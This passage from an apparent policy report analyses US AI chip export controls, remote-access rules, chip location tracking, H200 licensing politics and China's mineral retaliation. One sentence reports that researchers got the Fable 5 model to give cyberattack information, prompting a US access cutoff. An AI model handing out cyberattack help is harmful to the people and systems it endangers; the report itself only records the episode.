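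Much depends on how BIS handles the licences, which it will decide case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule states no factors for judging rentals to Chinese companies. An administration could therefore refuse or approve nearly all of them without changing the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, but the Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, and critics accuse its secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling an earlier crackdown on smuggling.

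Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 but may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar plans. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they want to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

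If China's compute doubles every year, losing a fifth of it would set its growth back about four months. If China lost a third of the compute that can train frontier models, the setback would be about seven months. ChinaTalk's estimate of six months falls between the two. Both calculations are simple and assume that Chinese companies lose all their rented chips and find no replacements.

There are also arguments for leaving remote access alone. Tan points out that the United States can no longer threaten to cut off access once it has done so, and that renting lets American intelligence see Chinese AI work it would otherwise miss. Supporters of the rule reply that it makes no sense to ban selling a chip but allow its use over the internet. Their argument is stronger for training, which can run anywhere, than for weapons that need a processor on board.

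### Tracking the chips

Export law alone provides no way to trace a chip after it leaves the seller. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders cleared the bill, along with others, for the defence package on 3 December.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

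Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, Eastland reports. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. The claim that tracking is impossible is now hard to defend, but the announcement doesn't show how well the software works against an owner who has physical access to the machine and wants to deceive it.

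Stronger methods would build the monitoring into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, it would not be widespread until after 2031. Tracking also does not prevent renting, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be. Officials need customer checks to identify the user, but Ansari notes that a customer rejected by one provider can divide its work among others that do not share information.

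### Hosts with no chokepoint

Malaysia and Singapore matter as ports and hosts rather than as suppliers, and many other countries could take over that role. After the White House accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand, the company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Because many sellers compete to host chips, denying China access works only if all of them refuse. Washington gets around this problem by acting through Nvidia, whose chips nearly every host wants.

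The host countries have much to lose from strict enforcement. American cloud companies have committed more than $21 billion to AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. One Singapore-based operator told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

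Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Neither measure prevents a Chinese company from openly renting chips that stay in Malaysia or Singapore. Singapore has also said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls.

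Washington can reward cooperation, since BIS will consider a country's export controls and its help with enforcement when it reviews licences for the five countries. But American auditors have found that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments. It needs local customs officers to inspect cargo and local registrars to disclose who owns companies, and these officials work for governments that had no part in making the policy. Tan also warns that costly checks could lead data centres in the region to buy Chinese chips. China currently has very few to export, so an operator that lost its supply from Nvidia would struggle to replace it.

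## Does the United States keep to its own controls?

Smugglers and cloud customers get around American controls, but the US government has also loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Eight months later it agreed to license the H200, which is about six times as powerful, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

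### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US limits of October 2023. When the administration began to require a licence for the chip, Nvidia forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion and later recorded $4.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reports that AMD said a similar restriction on its MI308 chip could cost it about $800 million. In July 2025 both companies announced that officials had promised to approve their licences.

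The administration had insisted during its trade talks with Beijing that the H20 was not up for discussion. After the reversal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had been a "negotiating chip" in those talks, in which Washington wanted rare earths. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, notes that Bessent had earlier denied any such exchange. Nvidia sold few H20s after the reversal. It told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales were about $50 million in the latest quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. Beijing had meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

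President Trump announced the decision to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, and BIS put it into its rules in January. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use or take production capacity away from those customers.

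The government's 25% share of the revenue is legally an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money when the chips arrive in the US from Taiwan for testing, before Nvidia sends them on to China. This detour has reportedly made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

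| H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese buyers | Number |
|---|---|
| Exporters requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that reached several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The first two figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) notes that the records list the approved orders as not shipped, but the records stop in May. The other two figures are from Reuters, as cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

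Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The figure covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H20 and the H200. If it included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each on average, far below the price of an H200, so it cannot include most of them. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. As of early December, BIS would still consider licences case by case, so American policy allowed sales that Nvidia was no longer making.

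Delivering every approved H200 would have raised China's stock of AI computing power by about 44%. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the running example, China's 10 units would have become more than 14, which is over the limit of 11 if the American stock triples each year but under the limit of 25 if it doubles. Delivering all 3.4 million chips that exporters requested would have taken China to about 27 units, over both limits. BIS approved only about a quarter of the requested chips, and Beijing then kept out most of the approved ones.

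### The Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, including all of America's partners in the coalition, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while more than 100 other countries faced limits. Israel, Iceland and much of eastern Europe were not in the top tier, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*.

When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended partners by giving them "second-tier" status, according to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025). The last complaint was real. *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (ABC News) reports that the European Commission welcomed the decision, and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told senators the rule sent 120 countries the message not to count on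 American AI. For these countries, the reversal made the United States a more dependable supplier.

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have restricted cloud companies that rented out computing power for Chinese AI training. BIS replaced that part with a warning that such training could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Kessler promised a new rule, which took 18 months to appear. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats this remote-access rule of November 2026 as a second version of the repealed one. The new rule is stricter on rented capacity, WilmerHale notes, since the old rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power in low-volume orders without a licence. BIS never enforced the old rule, so the rule blocked no shipments.

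### Do sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that America should want Chinese developers to use American chips. Developers who program Nvidia's chips come to rely on its software, and moving their work to a Huawei chip takes time and money. Nvidia's sales may also deprive Huawei of revenue it needs to improve its products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

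Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic called the H200 decision "crazy" at Davos in January 2026 and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company had told the Senate that China lagged meaningfully only in compute. If so, selling chips to China relieves the one shortage holding its laboratories back. Congressional critics such as Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks make much the same argument.

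The disagreement depends largely on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. If Huawei has unsold chips because customers prefer Nvidia's, imports reduce its revenue. But if Huawei can already sell everything it makes, imports give China more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

Beijing has acted as if it believes Huang. It held back H200s even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, probably because it expected imports to hurt Chinese chipmakers. But its refusal also weakens his case for selling, because Washington can't make China dependent by approving licences if Beijing can cap imports to leave Huawei enough customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused delivery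 even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Other evidence is mixed. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began planning to buy more Chinese chips after the remote-access rule, which fits Huang's claim that controls push customers towards his rivals. But Huawei's chip business also grew while Nvidia was selling the H20 legally. Supporters of sales say the revenue pays for American research, but this argument is weak while demand elsewhere exceeds supply. Kress said Nvidia's backlog was so large that the November rule would not reduce its total revenue.

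### Presidents, lobbyists and Congress

The president could make each of these changes without a vote in Congress. That gives companies a strong reason to lobby the White House, and Nvidia did so more successfully than anyone else.

In 2025 Senator Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required Nvidia to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia campaigned against it with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out of that year's defence bill. Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, Eastland reports. Trump cleared the H200 within weeks of the bill's exclusion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

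The timing of the H200 decision suggests that lobbying helped, but the decision also came during a trade truce with Beijing, and either could explain it. Nvidia's influence had limits. The administration never agreed to its request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The Megaspeed scandal then made Nvidia's closeness to the president a liability. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Representative Gregory Meeks has also raised a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. Neither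 allegation proves that money affected a licence, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and will be able to subpoena records.

The administration is divided. Bessent, who had described the H20 control as something to bargain with, has reportedly led criticism of Lutnick's enforcement. The Treasury also helped direct the November rule. Allies must therefore guess which department will prevail as well as who will be president.

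The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's latest effort, would limit that discretion. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that bans the most advanced chips permanently, so the length of the ban was still uncertain on 3 December. A ban that began at Blackwell would still allow licensing of the H200, which is a generation older.

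The bill would also treat chip exports more like arms sales and let Congress block licences. For arms sales, the president notifies Congress, which can pass a resolution to stop the deal. The president can veto the resolution, and only a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override the veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. If the chip procedure works similarly, it will probably do more to publicise licences than to prevent them. Publicity can still matter, since the November release of licensing data added to pressure for tighter controls within days.

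### Would allies trust a statute?

A statute is harder to trade away than a licensing policy, because changing it takes a vote of both chambers. How much this reassures an ally depends on how long the statute lasts. In the Cold War example, the ally refused a sale only if it put the probability of China going without above 0.6. Suppose every other supplier holds firm, and a president with a free hand trades the controls away with probability 0.2 in any year. The controls then survive five years with probability

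0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If a statute cuts the yearly risk to 0.05, the probability rises to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the ally cooperates. If the statute expires after 18 months and the president regains a free hand, it is only

0.95^1.5 × 0.8^3.5 ≈ 0.42,

and the ally keeps selling. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the difference between an 18-month ban and a permanent one matters so much. A ban of 18 months signed at the end of December 2026 would expire in mid-2028, before the next presidential election.

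A statute could also give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. BIS then issued the rule without those powers. A statute would still depend on the executive to enforce it, however. The Business Times column points out that both parties consider BIS short of experts, and that laws tend to weaken when the executive applies them reluctantly.

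### Restraint for allies, licences for Nvidia

The US government was asking other countries to coordinate their export controls while it prepared to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS, who calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". The Dutch trade minister made the same complaint in November when he opposed the MATCH Act.

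H200 sales to China do not take customers from ASML and could even bring it business, since more orders for TSMC and the Korean memory makers mean more demand for its machines. But the sales undermine the reason for ASML to give up Chinese revenue, which is to keep advanced computing power out of China. If Nvidia sells that computing power to China, Washington has shortened the delay that the Dutch gave up revenue to achieve.

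American companies have lost money to the controls too, as Nvidia's write-off shows. But the US government decided when those losses began and ended, and Dutch companies would have no say in its next reversal.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the United States imposed an export control that directly affected its allies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had released Fable 5 to customers worldwide three days earlier. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans.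 Its older models stayed available.

Fortune (2026) reports that the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. DW reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

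The government has not published its letter, and the reason for it is disputed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who got Fable to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

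Graylin and Rosenwasser call the restriction on Fable the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. For 18 days, a Dutch engineer could not legally use Fable, while a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train its own model.

Allied governments reacted strongly to the order. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Politicians in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also raised concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's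 *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. He thinks the order damaged trust in a similar way by treating allies as adversaries, and recalls that European distrust lasted long after the US government changed its practices. He also cites 135 government-funded projects to build national AI capacity in 46 countries. Many of those must have begun before June, so they are better evidence of an existing wish for independence than of the order's effect.

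Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposed in April that the United States and its partners add controls on access to AI models, because chip controls were weakening. Two months later the United States imposed such a control on its own. It published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies.

The order reduced the value of something Washington could offer in return for controls on China, even though it did not concern chipmaking equipment. In Amodei's "entente" strategy, countries that support the coalition receive a share of AI's benefits. A Dutch minister weighing that offer against ASML's sales now knows that the United States can withdraw it in an evening. Still, the reactions to the order were mostly calls for European or national AI, not threats to loosen controls on China.

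*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the episode with satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it, and the paper finds no other country on a credible path to independence. Europe will therefore probably keep using American models for years, but it has less reason to give up sales to China in return for access to them.

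## How can China retaliate?

China could retaliate against an ally that stops selling it chipmaking machines by restricting its own exports. Its chokepoints are mostly in cheap minerals that few people outside industry think about.

### What China can withhold

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Manufacturers need them most for permanent magnets, and small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep those magnets strong when a motor gets hot. China mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refines more than 90%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share of magnet production at 94%. Refining is the tighter chokepoint because many countries have the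 ore, but separating such similar metals takes hundreds of chemical steps and leaves waste that few communities want nearby.

China also has leverage over the supply of some mature-node chips, which are simpler chips made with older processes. More than 70% of the chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company that supplies carmakers, are assembled, tested or packaged in China (Tan, 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*).

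The gallium, antimony and graphite shares below are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

| Product | China's position | Main uses | Role in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium and magnets | Over 90% of refining, 94% of magnets | Car motors, wind turbines, missiles | Motors inside chipmaking tools |
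| Yttrium | Most of world output | Coatings for jet engines and gas turbines | Coatings inside etching machines |
| Gallium | 99% of primary output | Radar, LEDs, fast chargers | Radio and power chips, lasers for data links |
| Germanium | Largest producer and exporter | Night-vision lenses, optical fibre | Small additions to some chips |
| Antimony | 36% of mining | Ammunition, flame retardants, batteries | Slight |
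| Natural graphite | About 80% of output | Battery electrodes | Slight |
| Mature-node chips | Over 70% of Nexperia's packaging and testing | Airbags, lighting and power systems in cars | None in making AI processors |

Of the products China could withhold, yttrium matters most to chip factories. Etching machines carve patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that would also eat into the chamber walls without a protective coating of yttrium oxide. Tokyo Electron and Lam Research make these machines, so a long shortage could slow deliveries of tools and spare parts to every advanced fab, including TSMC's. Shortages of most of the other products would hurt carmakers, battery makers and arms manufacturers, which have a good deal of influence over the governments that set export controls on chips.

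### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China retaliated within a day when the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Its commerce ministry banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users and said it would generally refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States. The ministry also threatened people in other countries who passed Chinese materials on to Americans, much as American law applies to American chips abroad.

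In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. Magnet shipments collapsed in May, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month because it had run short of magnets. Beijing did not state its demands, but the timing left little doubt that it wanted the tariffs withdrawn. In July, Washington lifted restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed in May, as part of a deal to restore rare earth shipments.

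At the end of September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with controls that went much further than its April licensing. It required licences for five more rare earths, refining technology and some battery materials, and claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Under one notice, exporters would have needed case-by-case approval for material destined for logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, which would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies to TSMC and Samsung.

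The International Energy Agency has since warned that full use of these controls could put about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk (Kern 2026, *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*). The figure presumably counts the whole value of goods that need the minerals. Actual losses would be smaller, since manufacturers would ration the minerals, redesign products and draw on stocks.

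China obtained concessions within a month. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, he cut overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). Washington also delayed the Affiliates Rule for a year. In return, Beijing suspended the October controls for a year, resumed purchases of American soybeans and promised to curb the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

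The April licensing stayed in force and is still the source of most American complaints. American officials think China supplies only about two-thirds of the rare earths it promised, according to a summary of a Financial Times report in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) repeats an unnamed think tank's claim that rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan. But Chinese shipments of yttrium to America roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, though from a very low base.

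### Nexperia

Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule extended the same restrictions to Nexperia. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of the company's Dutch operations, and within days Zhang Xuezheng lost his post as chief executive. The government denied acting under American pressure, but Tan reports that court documents suggest otherwise, since Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might escape the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

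China wanted the Dutch intervention reversed, so it banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations and told the staff there to ignore orders from the Netherlands. The chips are cheap, but carmakers cannot simply replace them with parts that have not passed the same reliability tests. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close.

Beijing said on 1 November, two days after the Busan meeting, that it would ease the ban. The full halt had lasted about a month, though carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026. The Dutch government later reversed its decision to take control, as a goodwill gesture, and the delay to the Affiliates Rule removed the American restriction that had started the dispute. The chip ban was probably not the only reason for that delay, because China was also threatening Washington with its rare-earth controls at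 the time.

### Japan

The pressure on Japan has lasted longer and achieved less. On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told parliament that Japan could respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan if the attack threatened Japan's survival. Beijing demanded a retraction six days later. It also discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan and moved to stop Japanese seafood imports. According to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026), it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users on 6 January 2026. Across two rounds in February and June, it barred 40 Japanese organisations from receiving any dual-use goods and put another 40 on a watch list, according to Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026).

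Officially the measures concern Japan's armed forces, but customs data show a wider effect. China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes in the same period a year earlier, according to Kyodo figures in Sputnik's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026). Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that shipments of dysprosium and terbium had stopped by mid-year, but those of germanium and graphite had changed little. In August, magnet exports were 17% lower by volume than a year earlier, while exports of unwrought tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools, were down 95%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

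Sources disagree about how close Japan is to running out of yttrium. The Financial Times reported in October that stocks would last only months, and one Japanese official warned of a possible shortage by the end of the year. The government's chief spokesman denied that yttrium was about to run out, according to ifeng's *日媒：中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). Japanese trade statistics give the denial some support. Japan imported 204 tonnes of yttrium from all countries in the first half of 2026, down 74% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), which cites Nikkei. China shipped far less than that directly as oxide, so Japanese buyers must have found other routes or other forms of the metal, quite possibly including Chinese material resold through other countries.

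A year later, Takaichi has not retracted her remarks. In January she said they did not mean Japan would automatically join a war over Taiwan. In November she shook hands with Xi in Shenzhen but did not have a formal meeting with him.

### The truce in December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They had already extended the Busan truce to 10 January 2027. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with its new limits on remote access to AI chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders talked for an hour and left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

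| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth and battery controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027; exporters still need ordinary licences |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
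| Dual-use restrictions on Japan | In force |

The gallium suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) originally set the end date as 27 November 2026, but the ministry's notice of 23 November 2026 set a new period starting on 28 November. Reports give several end dates, partly because the other truce measures run out on 10 January.

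Beijing can retaliate in January by letting the suspensions expire, which it chose not to do in November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was waiting to see what Washington decided and added, "We do have many options." Xi also has reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

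The calm is fragile. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their components on 30 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

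### One member at a time

The coalition could easily absorb Japan's losses if every member shared them, but Chinese pressure works by concentrating them on one country. China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell by 98%, while its total exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes. All other countries together received about 916 tonnes, up from roughly 375 a year earlier, when the April 2025 licensing had cut their supply. Germany and South Korea were among those that received more, and both could now lose that extra supply if they side with Japan.

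The example of the Cold War ally shows how much it matters whether China concentrates its punishment on one member. That ally refused a sale only if it thought the probability that the rival would go without was above 3/5, or 0.6. If Beijing adds a punishment worth 1.5 units, the threshold rises to 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the same punishment were spread evenly over six members, each would lose 0.25 units, and the threshold would rise only to 3.25/5, or 0.65. China also loses nothing when a threat works, so it can turn to the next member with its supplies intact.

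The truce between Washington and Beijing makes it easier for China to target Japan separately. Beijing has paused many of its measures against the United States while keeping those against Japan, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes the curbs on Japan as calibrated to avoid American pushback. The curbs still affect the United States, however, because American arms makers buy Japanese parts that contain yttrium. Washington has asked Beijing to ship more yttrium to Japan, and reportedly told Beijing that it would not export engines for China's C919 airliner while the United States lacked the yttrium to make turbines.

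In the Nexperia case, the losses spread beyond the Netherlands to carmakers in Germany and Sweden. Tan argues that allies who are hurt by American decisions without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has so far loosened its controls on chipmaking machines under Chinese pressure, though Tan may still prove right. The clearest retreat on export controls came from the United States, the richest member, when it delayed the Affiliates Rule. Beijing has also not yet pushed as hard as it could against the lithography controls. A demand that the Dutch let ASML keep servicing its machines in China would be much easier to grant than a public retraction over Taiwan, and ASML would welcome it.

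### Stockpiles and new suppliers

Stockpiles offer the quickest protection, and they are cheap if a government buys in time. In 2025 Japan imported Chinese yttrium oxide at a rate of about 1,180 tonnes a year. Argus, a commodity price tracker, puts the price in China at $9,144 a tonne, so a year's supply would have cost about $11 million. At the European price of about $1.15 million a tonne, the same amount would now cost nearly $1.4 billion. Japan plans to draw on state stocks, but nobody knows how much yttrium is held by companies outside China.

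New production will take longer. Trump said in November that America would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, but that is very hard to believe given the known projects.

- Lynas, an Australian company, expects to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028.
- USA Rare Earth has delivered samples of yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado, to a single customer.
- MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, said in July 2025 that a second magnet factory would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with commissioning to begin in 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024.
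- The American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a plan in October 2025 to recover up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year at an alumina refinery in Western Australia, about a tenth of world supply.

Gallium should be the easiest of these chokepoints to remove, because it is a by-product of a metal industry that many countries already have. The coalition will probably remain vulnerable to Chinese restrictions on yttrium and the heavy rare earths used in magnets until at least 2028.

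A refinery that makes money at $1.15 million a tonne would fail if China resumed free exports at anything near its domestic price, so private companies want a guaranteed minimum price before they build. Japan's finance minister has said price floors are under consideration. China's 2026 decrees add another risk because they also let Beijing penalise firms that it thinks threaten its supply chains, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). A carmaker that drops a Chinese magnet supplier might fall under them.

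China cut off Japan's rare earths during a dispute in 2010, and Japan has since spent heavily on other mines and on recycling. Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70% of its tungsten from scrap. Yet China still supplied 66% of Japan's imports of rare-earth metals in 2025, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The G7 countries have promised to depend on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030, but that target would leave China with most of its leverage.

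### What retaliation costs China

China loses almost no export income by withholding rare earths. It sold $584 million of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026, according to customs figures in The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The value rose 46% from a year earlier even though the volume fell 9%. The 869 tonnes of yttrium oxide that Japan did not receive would have been worth about $8 million at Chinese prices.

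By contrast, China exported $341 billion of integrated circuits in the same ten months, nearly 600 times as much. Some of these came from foreign-owned plants, including those of Samsung and SK hynix, but a general export ban on mature-node chips would still badly hurt Chinese manufacturers. Beijing is therefore more likely to do what it did with Nexperia and block exports of one company's products that few other suppliers can replace.

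The larger harms to China from a mineral ban are delayed and indirect. Each ban gives foreign governments another reason to fund refineries that would otherwise be unprofitable, and to restrict exports of goods that China cannot yet make, such as jet engines. Chinese chip factories could also suffer, because they buy many of their etching machines from Tokyo Electron, and those machines need yttrium.

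## How fast can China make its own chips?

Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle or rent foreign AI chips if factories in China could make enough good ones. These factories are making more AI chips in 2026 than ever before, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power this year as Nvidia.

### Processors

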